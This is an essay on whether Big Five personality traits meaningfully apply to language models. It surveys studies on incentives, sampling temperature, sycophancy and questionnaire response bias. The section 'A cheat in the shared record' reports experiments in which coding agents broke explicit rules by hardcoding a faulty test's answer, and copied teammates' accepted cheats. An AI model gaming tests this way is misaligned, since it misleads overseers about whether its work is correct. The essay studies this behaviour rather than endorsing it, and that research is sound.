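When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to do well, the resulting texts beat those written without it 76.8% of the time. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. The models could therefore improve, and the judges could tell when they did, but a preferred outcome didn't have this effect. Sofroniew and colleagues had found that strengthening pleasant emotion vectors made Claude prefer an activity more. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows why a preference is weak evidence of a drive to obtain something.

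In one result, however, the models' work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. It won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause, so a described consequence can affect how well a model works. But the researchers chose causes that post-training had probably taught models to oppose, so the drop may be a mild form of refusal.

These incentives were imaginary, and a model may have no reason to treat them as real. People might not work harder either if a stranger promised them $1,000 for a summary. A more convincing experiment would promise and deliver something an agent could use, such as extra computing time for a later part of its task.

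### Gains, losses and learning

Reward sensitivity should also affect how a model weighs gains against losses. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. People doing this task react about equally strongly to gains and losses of the same size. Eight of the nine post-trained models reacted more strongly to gains, as we might expect an extravert to do, and the ninth did so only for larger amounts. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

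The pattern depended on how the researchers asked, though. They described the ratings with the formula *rating* = *β* × *amount*^*ρ*, where *β* sets the overall strength and *ρ* determines how quickly the rating grows with the amount. In the two models they studied most closely, *ρ* was about .2 when each amount came in a separate prompt, so a win ten times as large raised the rating by a factor of only 10^.2, or about 1.6. When the same models rated all the amounts in one list, *ρ* rose to between .87 and .98, making the ratings almost proportional to the money, and the extra weight on gains disappeared or reversed. A disposition to respond more to gains shouldn't vanish when the questions are put in a list, even though people's ratings also change when they compare things side by side.

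It also mostly vanished when the models had to choose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. In research on human choices, *λ* is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain, and a classic estimate is 2.25. Ignoring diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts, a coin toss that wins £10 or loses £6 is worth .5 × 10 − .5 × 2.25 × 6, or −1.75, to a person with that *λ*, who would turn it down. With a *λ* of 1.1, it is worth 1.7, so the person would accept it. The models' estimates ranged from .88 to 1.59. Most of the models chose the option with the higher average payoff, and their ratings of how outcomes would feel didn't reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did.

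GPT-4o mini accepted 54% of the gambles that were worse than the certain amount, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted only 32% of the gambles that were better. The models could differ in boldness, but bad calculation would produce similar figures.

In Gray's theory, the behavioral activation system also directs learning, since an animal has to discover where rewards come from. A researcher could test for this within a single conversation by letting a model choose repeatedly between two buttons, one that gives a point 70% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. Language models are good at picking up patterns in text, so a shift toward the better button wouldn't be enough to show that reward was driving the learning. The researcher would also need to vary what the points could be exchanged for. If the model learned equally fast whether the points could be exchanged for something it had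 chosen before or for nothing, it would be learning from information and not from reward.

### Energy

An energetic person gets a lot done before getting tired. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of tiredness, because a chatbot's thousandth conversation of the day begins with the same weights as its first. Its answers may get worse late in a very long conversation, when it has more text to keep track of, but starting a new conversation fixes this without any rest. Ordinary language models also have no good counterpart to general arousal, which Eysenck put at the center of extraversion.

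Activity level is more promising. The NEO-PI-R treats activity as one of six parts of extraversion, and a researcher can count a model's words, steps or tool uses. But the people running the model control much of this. Belotti and colleagues set the reasoning effort to "high" on models that offered the setting, and limited every answer to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), of which up to 80% could go to reasoning. With a lower setting, the same models might have looked less energetic.

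The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model writes. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the appeal to do well lengthened incident reports by an average of 66 words and essays by 17.

These controls don't fully determine how much a model does, since it can stop well short of its limit, and training affects how soon it stops. If twenty models with the same settings and instructions consistently differed in how much they did, we could reasonably call that a difference in activity level, but it might not be part of extraversion. An agent that runs fifteen searches when three would do could be energetic, thorough or inefficient, and wordiness could come from a habit of adding disclaimers.

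### Sociability

Much of human sociability consists of seeking out company. Extraverts go to parties, call their friends and sit down next to strangers. A chatbot's conversations begin when a user writes to it, so counting them measures the chatbot's popularity rather than its sociability.

Within a conversation, a model has more freedom. It can raise a topic nobody asked about, end its answers with questions that keep the user talking, or add personal remarks when asked only for a recipe. Researchers could measure these habits by giving many models the same opening messages, with no instructions about style. They would then have to check whether the habits correlate across models. A model that asks many questions may only be asking them to clarify the task, and one that prolongs every conversation may have learned to in training that favored longer chats.

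Warmth is also hard to assign to the right dimension. Smillie and colleagues place pleasure in social contact under enthusiasm, and sympathy and empathy under agreeableness. A chatbot's "I'm so sorry to hear that" expresses sympathy, while "I love talking about this!" is closer to enthusiasm, though it could just be politeness.

The social attention theory is easier to test in a group. In a chat with five people, a researcher could count how often a model spoke without being addressed, told jokes or turned the discussion to itself. This would measure attention-seeking behavior but not show whether the model wanted attention.

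Researchers can study something closer to choosing company in agents that can contact people. Suppose an agent can find a missing figure by searching a folder or by asking a colleague, and both take equally long. An agent that usually asks behaves more sociably than one that usually searches. The researcher could make some colleagues friendly and others rude. If the agent asked only the friendly ones, its choices would fit the reward theory better than a general liking for company.

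### Extraversion scores and sampling temperature

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely word, and higher temperatures give less likely words a better chance. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, extraversion scores tended to rise (r = .50) and neuroticism scores tended to fall (r = −.59). The other three dimensions showed no significant relationship with temperature.

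This makes it hard to treat the scores as traits, because changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights. Whoever runs the model can change the temperature between one question and the next, and we wouldn't say that a person became an extravert and then an introvert again in a few seconds.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare the result with human research linking creativity to high extraversion and low neuroticism, though they don't treat temperature as a psychological quality. The explanation may be more mundane. Suppose a model answers an extraversion item with the following probabilities at temperature 1.

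| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | .10 | .60 | .20 | .08 | .02 |

The average rating is 2.3. At a temperature of 0, the model always answers 2. At a temperature of 2, each probability becomes proportional to its square root, which spreads the answers out and raises the average to 2.6. The model looks more extraverted only because its answers are more random. Randomness would lower a neuroticism score in the same way if the model's most likely answers put it above the middle of the scale. The researchers noticed that scores were fairly stable up to a temperature of about 0.5 and unstable after that, which fits this explanation.

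We could test every model at a standard temperature, just as we measure people's personalities when they are sober. This would work if the models ranked in the same order at other temperatures, even as their scores changed. We can't tell from the study whether they do, because each model answered the questionnaire only once at each setting. The prompt also told the models to answer as if they were human, so the scores describe an imagined person at least as much as the model.

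### Enthusiasm and assertiveness

The two aspects of extraversion involve feeling to different degrees. Smillie and colleagues asked 437 Australian students how well various emotion words described them in general. Overall extraversion correlated .65 with excited, energetic feelings but only .08 with relaxed, calm ones. A chatbot that stays calm under pressure may therefore be low in neuroticism, but its calm is no sign of extraversion. The aspects had their own patterns:

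| Feelings | Assertiveness | Assertiveness, with enthusiasm held constant | Enthusiasm | Enthusiasm, with assertiveness held constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy, pleased | .21 | −.04 | .53 | .50 |
| Excited, energetic | .49 | .31 | .62 | .51 |
| Intense, aroused | .45 | .36 | .32 | .14 |

Assertive students were somewhat happier than others (a correlation of .21), but only to the extent that they were also enthusiastic. Assertiveness correlated at .46 with enthusiasm, which correlated at .53 with happiness, so the part of the correlation that runs through enthusiasm is .46 × .53, or .24. Subtracting this from .21 leaves −.03, and adjusting for the variation that enthusiasm explains makes the contribution of assertiveness by itself −.04.

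They still had their own link to energetic and intense feelings. In a second study, of 262 American adults, even this link nearly disappeared once enthusiasm was held constant. Enthusiasm seems to account for most of the feeling in extraversion.

This makes enthusiasm the harder aspect to apply to a language model. Researchers can compare how often models use exclamation marks or praise the user's ideas, but enthusiasm in people includes enjoying company and rewards, and no experiment has shown that a model enjoys either. Some of the behavior doesn't apply well either. One item is about warming up quickly to others, but many chatbots are as warm in their first message as in their twentieth.

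Assertiveness applies better to models because its items describe taking the lead. However, Smillie and colleagues describe assertiveness as reflecting a drive to seek and approach rewards, and models showed little sign of such a drive in the incentive experiments. A model that takes charge of a group task probably does so for some other reason, such as training that favored initiative. If assertiveness is defined as the behavior the items describe, that reason doesn't matter, and researchers can measure assertiveness in models now. They would first need to remove any instruction to wait for approval, since an agent that follows such an instruction may be no less assertive than one that never received it.

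## Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness

Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness each have one aspect that observers can judge fairly well from what a language model does. For example, a user can often tell from one reply whether a model was courteous or thorough. Each trait also has an aspect that involves feeling, effort or absorption, which is harder to apply to a model. The stand-ins in this table are suggestions, not established measures.

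| Aspect | What could stand in for it in a model | What has no known counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness | Courtesy; not pressuring or exploiting people | Holding back an urge to be rude |
| Compassion | Noticing distress and changing the help to suit it | Feeling for the other person |
| Orderliness | Consistent methods; keeping to rules | Discomfort at a mess |
| Industriousness | Finishing long tasks without cutting corners | Fatigue and boredom |
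| Intellect | Working on hard problems when easier ones would do | Enjoying the problem |
| Openness | Exploring beyond the task; original writing | Getting lost in music or a daydream |

### Politeness and compassion

Politeness is the easiest of the six to apply. DeYoung and colleagues' items for it include "Insult people" and "Take advantage of others", both of which lower a person's score, and a researcher can look for either in a transcript. Someone who hides their anger behind a polite reply gets the same score as someone who never felt angry. "Respect authority" is less straightforward because a model answers to more than one authority, and it can't respect both the user and the developer when the user asks for something the developer has forbidden.

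Politeness can also conflict with honesty. Straightforwardness and modesty, two narrower traits within agreeableness, are only weakly related to the rest of it, and the psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee moved them into a sixth dimension called honesty-humility. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that splitting agreeableness into two aspects might make the sixth dimension unnecessary. Under either scheme, researchers need to measure honesty separately in chatbots. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan is pleasant to the person who wrote it, so a careless test of agreeableness would give it a high score even though it is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

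Models may also equate agreeableness with giving in more than people do. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used lists of adjectives to give three models different personalities, then had them argue over a refund for a sports jersey. They compared the results with 248 dialogues in which people had role-played the same dispute. People's personalities didn't predict how much they got of what they wanted, but in all three models the more agreeable agents got less. This may be partly because the researchers had made an apology matter more to those agents.

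Compassion is harder to apply to a model because it combines noticing that someone is suffering, feeling something about it and trying to help. A model can notice suffering and try to help. Suppose two users ask how to cancel a flight, and one mentions that her father has just died. A model could add a sentence of condolence and otherwise give both the same answer. Or it could tell her about bereavement refunds, offer to write the email to the airline and leave out the upgrade options. In the second reply, her situation changes the help as well as the tone, and a researcher could score that difference over hundreds of pairs of requests.

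Whether this would be compassion depends on how important feeling is to compassion. Most of us would call a doctor who treats patients kindly but feels nothing for them considerate, and would hesitate to call her compassionate. By that standard, researchers can already measure how considerate a model is, but they would need to know whether models feel anything before they could measure compassion.

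### Orderliness and industriousness

DeYoung and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Costa, McCrae and Dye that divides conscientiousness into a proactive side, which includes commitment to work, and an inhibitive side, which includes moral scrupulousness and caution. A later analysis of seven personality inventories found six factors, but two of them, industriousness and order, covered nearly all the scales from the two inventories designed to measure parts of the Big Five.

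Orderliness is largely visible in what someone produces, but neat formatting can be misleading in a model. Many chatbots organize every answer under headings because their developers or raters liked such answers, and the same chatbot may leave three copies of one function in a program. A fair test would measure order where users are unlikely to see it. Orderliness also includes concern for rules, since one of its items is "See that rules are observed".

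Industriousness depends more on what a person has to overcome. Its items include "Find it difficult to get down to work", "Waste my time" and "Am easily distracted". People differ on these partly because work is tiring and there is usually something more pleasant to do. If a person never got tired or bored, we could still admire how much she finished, but we wouldn't give her much credit for self-discipline, and much the same is true of a language model.

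Language models have a closer counterpart to temptation than to fatigue. An agent writing a program may find an easy way to pass the tests without solving the problem, and its training may have favored any solution that passes. If it does the harder work anyway, it is resisting a tendency to take the shortcut, even if it doesn't feel tempted. Industriousness in a model would then mean persisting when an easier option is available. This definition leaves out persisting while exhausted, which is much of what people mean by hard work.

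### Intellect and openness

DeYoung and colleagues borrow a description of openness as having two sides, an interest in truth and an interest in beauty. The items for intellect mix interest ("Like to solve complex problems") with ability ("Think quickly" and "Have a rich vocabulary"). In people the two tend to go together, since people practice what they enjoy and getting good at something makes it more enjoyable. A language model gets its vocabulary from training, whether or not anything interests it. Nearly all current models would also score at the top on the ability items, so those items couldn't distinguish between them.

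Curiosity is easier to see when the task doesn't require it. A researcher could ask an agent to add up a column of sales figures in which every value for March is double the value for February. The agent can add the figures correctly without investigating this pattern. Some agents would report the sum and stop, while others might look into the pattern first. Because an agent might do so out of caution rather than curiosity, the researcher could also include oddities that couldn't affect anyone's decision, such as a customer list in which every surname is also the name of a river.

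The openness aspect includes the items "Get deeply immersed in music" and, scored in reverse, "Seldom daydream". A text-only model hears no music, and an ordinary chatbot does no computing between messages, so it has no idle time in which to daydream. A model can write an unusual poem, but the items are mainly about how art affects the person who encounters it.

Openness may also be a less distinct category inside at least one model. Zhang and colleagues selected one feature for each of five traits, and the openness feature was the worst at separating high-trait from low-trait reactions. Paraphrasing shrank its advantage by another 28%. Another openness feature might have done better.

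### When good behavior is what the training was for

Developers try to make their models agreeable and diligent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic says the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. Claude's conduct largely matches that description. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations, found that Claude mostly expresses values related to competent, supportive help. Claude strongly resisted users' values in only 3% of conversations, typically when users asked for something likely to break Anthropic's rules.

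Training creates a confound that human personality research doesn't have in the same form. If a developer writes that a model should be warm and thorough, and rewards answers that are, high scores on agreeableness and conscientiousness may show only that the model complies with the specification. Similarly, a hotel receptionist who smiles at every guest might be following a staff manual, so we'd want to see how she behaves outside work before calling her friendly.

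If Costa and McCrae are right that upbringing has little lasting effect on traits, human traits aren't mainly the result of instruction, while a model's good manners may be. This weakens the usual reply that a trained model can have real character because adults do, even though their parents praised them for sharing and scolded them for leaving a mess.

A tendency can be a trait regardless of its origin. Someone who becomes patient through twenty years of teaching small children is a patient person, even though her job required patience. Training can give a model lasting tendencies, and these can count as traits too.

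The training does cause other problems.

Most developers want much the same conduct from their models, which leaves little difference between models to measure. Suppose a politeness test has an error variance of 0.25. If true politeness has a variance of 1 among people, real differences account for 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variation in their scores. If the variance among models is only 0.1, real differences account for 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25), or 29%, and the rest is measurement error.

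Training can also make unrelated habits correlate. If the same raters reward courtesy and careful checking, models with more of this training will show more of both, and a factor analysis could find a "good assistant" factor that reflects the raters' preferences.

Training may also change a model's behavior only in situations like the ones it covered. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. For example, a model might be gentle with grieving users because its training included many of them, but brusque with a user who is embarrassed. That model has learned something narrower than compassion.

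A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports that training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its conduct in tests that looked nothing like that material. Demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough on their own, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. This suggests that we can distinguish a trait from compliance with particular examples by measuring conduct in situations the training left out, just as we might observe the receptionist on a day off.

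### The Personality Illusion

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) examined how post-training affects personality scores and whether those scores predict behavior. They tested 18 models: six pretrained models, their post-trained versions, and six larger post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. The team asked each model every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

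Models with higher openness, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism scores were more likely to be post-trained. With the other scores held constant, a one standard deviation increase in openness multiplied the odds that a model was post-trained by about 4.4, and the same increase in agreeableness multiplied them by 2.1. Higher conscientiousness was associated with lower odds, but not significantly. The questionnaires therefore partly support the concern about trained scores, but not for conscientiousness, where we would most expect an effect because developers want models to work diligently.

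Post-training also made scores more consistent from run to run, though the change wasn't significant for agreeableness. In post-trained models, all five dimensions were associated with self-regulation, mostly in the directions found in people, while in pretrained models only conscientiousness and agreeableness were. This could mean that post-training produces a more human personality structure, or that it teaches models to describe themselves as good assistants, who are calm, open, kind and self-controlled.

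The behavioral tests help to decide between these possibilities. In the risk-taking test, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after it was told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In the sycophancy test, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tests covered social stereotyping, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether that confidence held steady when the model reviewed its answer.

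Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreeableness matched the predictions most often, at 62% across all its associations, but that was still within the range of chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82%.

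Instructions to adopt a personality gave a similar result. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. Telling them to be self-controlled also raised their self-reported self-control but didn't reliably change how many cards they turned over. Kwon and colleagues' agreeable negotiators did behave differently, so a personality prompt can affect behavior in some tasks. An agent has many turns to act agreeable in a negotiation, but only one chance to switch its answer in the sycophancy test.

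Two features of the study weaken it as evidence against traits. Han and colleagues fitted their statistics separately for each model, so many of the results compare runs of the same model. The corresponding claim about people, that agreeable people conform more than disagreeable ones, compares different individuals. If a model's agreeableness were perfectly stable, its scores would differ between runs only by noise, and those differences would not predict its behavior. The team also found few consistent associations when it pooled the models, but 12 models is a small sample for comparing models with one another.

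The sycophancy test is also an uncertain measure of agreeableness. The dilemmas had no correct answer, so a model may have changed its answer because the user's view was reasonable. All the models tested were non-reasoning models and are now well behind the frontier. Even so, the result is consistent with the gap Contreras found between models' self-descriptions and their behavior.

### A cheat in the shared record

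If self-reports can't establish the trait, the evidence has to come from conduct that is reasonably stable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to conscientiousness in AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could follow the rule and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by making the program return the test's wrong answer.

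When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labeled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule were the same throughout.

Anyone who had tested these agents alone would have called them scrupulous. The experiments also suggest why they changed, and not every explanation reflects badly on their character. The agents may have taken the acceptance of a cheat as permission, just as an employee who sees a manager approve something the handbook forbids may conclude that the handbook is out of date. When single agents with no teammates' work to look at read one added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68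 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Permission doesn't fully explain the cheating, because 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected. Agents could also see from the record that the cheat worked, whereas every honest attempt had failed. A chat message from the cheater recommending the approach didn't increase cheating. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it. This suggests the copying wasn't misplaced agreeableness, a wish to go along with the team. A warning from an honest agent cut the number who cheated to 18.

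The change also didn't last beyond the conversation. Vaid then gave the agents a second problem with nothing in the record. Within the same conversation, the cheating rate on the second problem was 70% if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The exposure had temporarily changed the agents' behavior through the text in their context, without altering the tendency that a new conversation starts from.

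### Do situations leave room for traits?

Psychologists had this argument about people long before language models existed. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that behavior in one situation only weakly predicts behavior in another, which seemed to leave little for traits to explain. According to *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), people turned out to vary a great deal, but psychologists kept the idea of traits by defining them differently. In one collection of Reddit posts, differences within the same person made up 72–74% of the variation, though that includes measurement noise. Whole Trait Theory allows for such variation by defining a trait as a distribution of states around a stable level.

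Gordon Allport, whose work Zhang and colleagues draw on, thought that different actions could express the same trait if they served the same function. Agreeableness might appear as reassurance in one situation and compromise in another. On this view, a model could have a trait without acting the same way everywhere, and a researcher who counts only one kind of act, such as apologies, could miss it.

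So an agent that cheats in one situation and not in another may still have a trait, provided that agents differ from one another consistently across situations. Vaid's experiments allow a rough check of this, because three models faced the same task with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
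| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated most in every column, as we'd expect of a trait. GPT-4.1 cheated less than Terra when no cheat was in view, though that gap is small enough to be chance, and much more than Terra when one was. One accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 60 for GPT-4.1 and about 7 for Terra. Harry and Feng would call this an interaction between the individual and the situation. Mischel came to think that such patterns were themselves a stable part of personality. For example, one child is aggressive when teased but not when scolded, and another only when scolded.

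The situation accounts for about 77% of the variation in the first two columns, the model for 18% and the interaction between them for 5%. These figures leave out Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. Including it, with 0% in both columns, raises the model's share to 50% and lowers the situation's to 35%. The shares depend heavily on which models and situations a researcher includes, as they do in studies of people.

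Ordinary conversations show smaller differences. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) scored 309,815 conversations with three Claude models on several scales, including one from warmth to rigor. After adjustment for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 toward rigor. If the scores follow a normal curve, a random Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a random Opus one about 58% of the time. With 100 conversations from each model, Sonnet's average would be warmer about 97% of the time.

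Similarly, we can judge a person's warmth much better from a year of their behavior than from one afternoon. But the averages also varied with the language of the conversation. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so a researcher comparing models needs to sample the same languages for each. The warmth expressed in these conversations is also a kind of conduct, closer to considerateness than to felt compassion.

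Models playing assigned characters, by contrast, are too consistent. In Harry and Feng's tests, simulated people with fixed written profiles behaved almost identically in every situation, far more than real people do. A model told to be conscientious may therefore look more consistent than any human, while the same model without a profile changes its behavior when one line appears in a shared file. So consistency under a personality prompt is poor evidence of a trait in the model itself.

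The strongest candidate for a stable trait in these studies is Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat. It kept refusing in the situation that changed the OpenAI models most, though this evidence comes only from programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid also mentions work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and setups differed. Hu and colleagues also point out that a model may copy less because it finds a cheat hard to carry out. Until someone tests the same models in both setups, we can't tell whether the rule-keeping is general to Claude models or specific to one version or one kind of task.

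## Whether the five dimensions appear when many models are tested

An item can make sense for language models even if they don't differ on it. "Answers in complete sentences" describes chatbots, but nearly all of them would get the same score. Items on which models do differ may still not form a dimension. Conscientiousness is a dimension among models only if those that follow instructions most carefully also tend to finish long tasks and keep their files in order. If these habits vary independently, each might be a separate trait, but a conscientiousness score would average unrelated things.

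Experts can judge whether an item makes sense by reading it. To find out whether a dimension exists, researchers need data from many models.

### Rewording the items

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues rewrote the 44-item Big Five Inventory to avoid references to human experiences and feelings, and called the new version BFI-LLM. In *LMLPA* (2024), Zheng, Wang and colleagues turned the same inventory into open questions. The model being tested answers each question in a sentence, and another language model scores the answer.

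| Original item | BFI-LLM | LMLPA: "To what extent do you..." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is depressed, blue" | "Focuses on negative aspects" | "generate text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy" |
| "Worries a lot" | "Focuses on potential problems" | "express uncertainty in your responses" |
| "Is relaxed, handles stress well" | "Handles difficult interactions well" | "generate consistent and coherent responses when facing complex tasks" |
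| "Can be moody" | "Shows unpredictable shifts in tone" | "shift tones or sentiment unexpectedly within a conversation" |
| "Is full of energy" | "Is dynamic and engaging" | "generate text that demonstrates a high level of dynamism and engagement" |
| "Tends to be disorganized" | Unchanged | "tend to generate non-logical answers" |

A reader could check most of the new items against a transcript, which is an improvement, but several no longer match the original trait. A good code reviewer focuses on potential problems without being a worrier. A chatbot that admits it is unsure would score higher on neuroticism in LMLPA than one that bluffs. Giving coherent answers to complex tasks and giving logical answers are both mainly signs of ability, so a more capable model would appear both calmer and more conscientious. Rewording can therefore create a correlation between dimensions that the original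 items measured separately.

Zheng and colleagues found four components in the answers to their questionnaire instead of five, with items for neuroticism, conscientiousness and openness overlapping. They attribute the overlap to the similar ways these traits affect people's language. The items would also overlap if all three sets partly measured ability.

The five psychology experts who reviewed the LMLPA questions all found neuroticism difficult to adapt. Three supported adding a stressful situation to the question, such as an emotional or very difficult prompt. This resembles the experiments in which researchers rejected Gemma's answers, except that here the model only describes how it would react.

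Tosato and colleagues gave open models the original and reworded versions of the inventory, with the questions in many different orders. Answers to the reworded items varied about as much as answers to the originals, and each answer was less certain. The researchers call the reworded items a preliminary check, but the result suggests that references to human life aren't the main reason for the instability.

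The answer format made more difference. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, 16 answers changed on the original inventory and 6 on theirs. Open answers also helped them catch two answers with the same meaning that a program reading only the frequency words would have recorded as opposites. Asked about disrespectful text, GPT-4 Turbo answered once that it "never" writes any and once that it "always" tries to be respectful.

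### The 244-model study

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories. Items adapted for language models could reach an adequate level, while the original human items did not. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families to test the five dimensions. Unsuitable wording is therefore a less likely explanation for their results.

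Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so knowing which model had answered would hardly help to predict a score. If the scores had an overall standard deviation of one point, the part due to the model would have a standard deviation of √.03, or about .17 points.

The five-factor structure didn't appear either. Four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. In the student data from DeYoung and colleagues, volatility and withdrawal, the two halves of a single human dimension, correlated at only .59. The two studies may have calculated their correlations differently, but the gap is large.

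Zierahn and colleagues, the same group, had earlier reviewed whether models have traits. They required a trait to be internal, stable over time, consistent across situations, different between individuals, relevant to behavior and a good summary of it. The review had to rely on scattered studies for differences between individuals, so the 3% figure is more direct evidence that Big Five scores don't meet that requirement.

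Post-training may explain part of the merger. Zierahn and colleagues compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. Mixing the two kinds of model in one sample can therefore make two dimensions correlate even if they are unrelated within each kind. If half of the sample is post-trained, and post-training raises both dimensions by *d* standard deviations, their correlation across the whole sample is (*d*/2)² / (1 + (*d*/2)²). A rise of two standard deviations produces a correlation of .5, but a correlation of .92 would require a rise of nearly seven. So something else probably links the dimensions too, such as differences in how strongly training pushed each model toward good answers, or differences in how models use the rating scale.

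The earlier review suggests that extraversion was the dimension that stayed separate, rather than neuroticism, which depends most on feeling. Models tended to score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, while the findings for extraversion were mixed. If a general tendency to give flattering answers caused the merger, extraversion would be the least likely to join it. This is an inference from the review, but the argument about affect doesn't depend on it. Four of the five dimensions merged, so they must have included conscientiousness, agreeableness or both, and psychologists describe both largely by conduct.

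### Agreeing with opposite statements

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content, so test designers include statements that describe opposite traits. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Models often don't follow this pattern. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, reports that models frequently agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

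Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how much this matters. They treat an answer as the sum of a trait, a response bias and noise. A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labeled option, whatever the item is about. On a scale from 1 to 5, let *F* be a respondent's average answer to the items that point toward a trait, and *R* the average answer to the items that point away from it. Then:

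- estimated trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2
- estimated bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

A person who averages 4 on the worry items and 2 on the calm items has a neuroticism of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a neuroticism of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1. This model would look fairly neurotic if a researcher used only the worry items, and fairly calm if she used only the calm items.

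The same reasoning applies to a whole sample. When respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* have a low *R*, so the two scores correlate negatively. When respondents differ mainly in bias, the scores correlate positively. Meyer and colleagues calculated this correlation for 56 post-trained models and 20,993 people who had answered the same 300 items.

| Dimension | Correlation in models | 95% confidence interval | Correlation in people |
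| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | .73 | .58 to .83 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | .64 | .45 to .77 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | .81 | .69 to .88 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | .61 | .42 to .75 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | .68 | .51 to .80 | −.82 |

If *ρ* is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*) / 2 of the stable differences between respondents. For neuroticism, this share is 84% in models and 9% in people. For conscientiousness, it is 82% in models and 13% in people.

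Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between .55 and .74. The result also hardly changed when the researchers removed reverse items that contained a negation, so trouble with words like "not" doesn't fully explain it. Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so a shared tendency to agree too much doesn't explain the bias.

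Response bias can also make a bad test look reliable. If a test has only forward items, a model that always leans toward 4 or 5 answers them all alike, and the items seem to measure the same thing. Suppose instead that a test has five forward and five reverse items, and researchers flip the answers to the reverse items before adding up the score. If models differ only in bias, the 20 pairs of items that point the same way might correlate at .6, and the 25 pairs that point opposite ways at −.6. The average correlation is then (20 × .6 − 25 × .6) / 45, or about −.07, so the test no longer looks reliable.

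This is close to what happened across 29 personality and risk measures. The larger a measure's share of reverse items, the less its items correlated with one another in models (r = −.95), and this relationship was much weaker in people (r = −.41). On tests with few or no reverse items, the reliability of the models' scores was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would normally regard as good.

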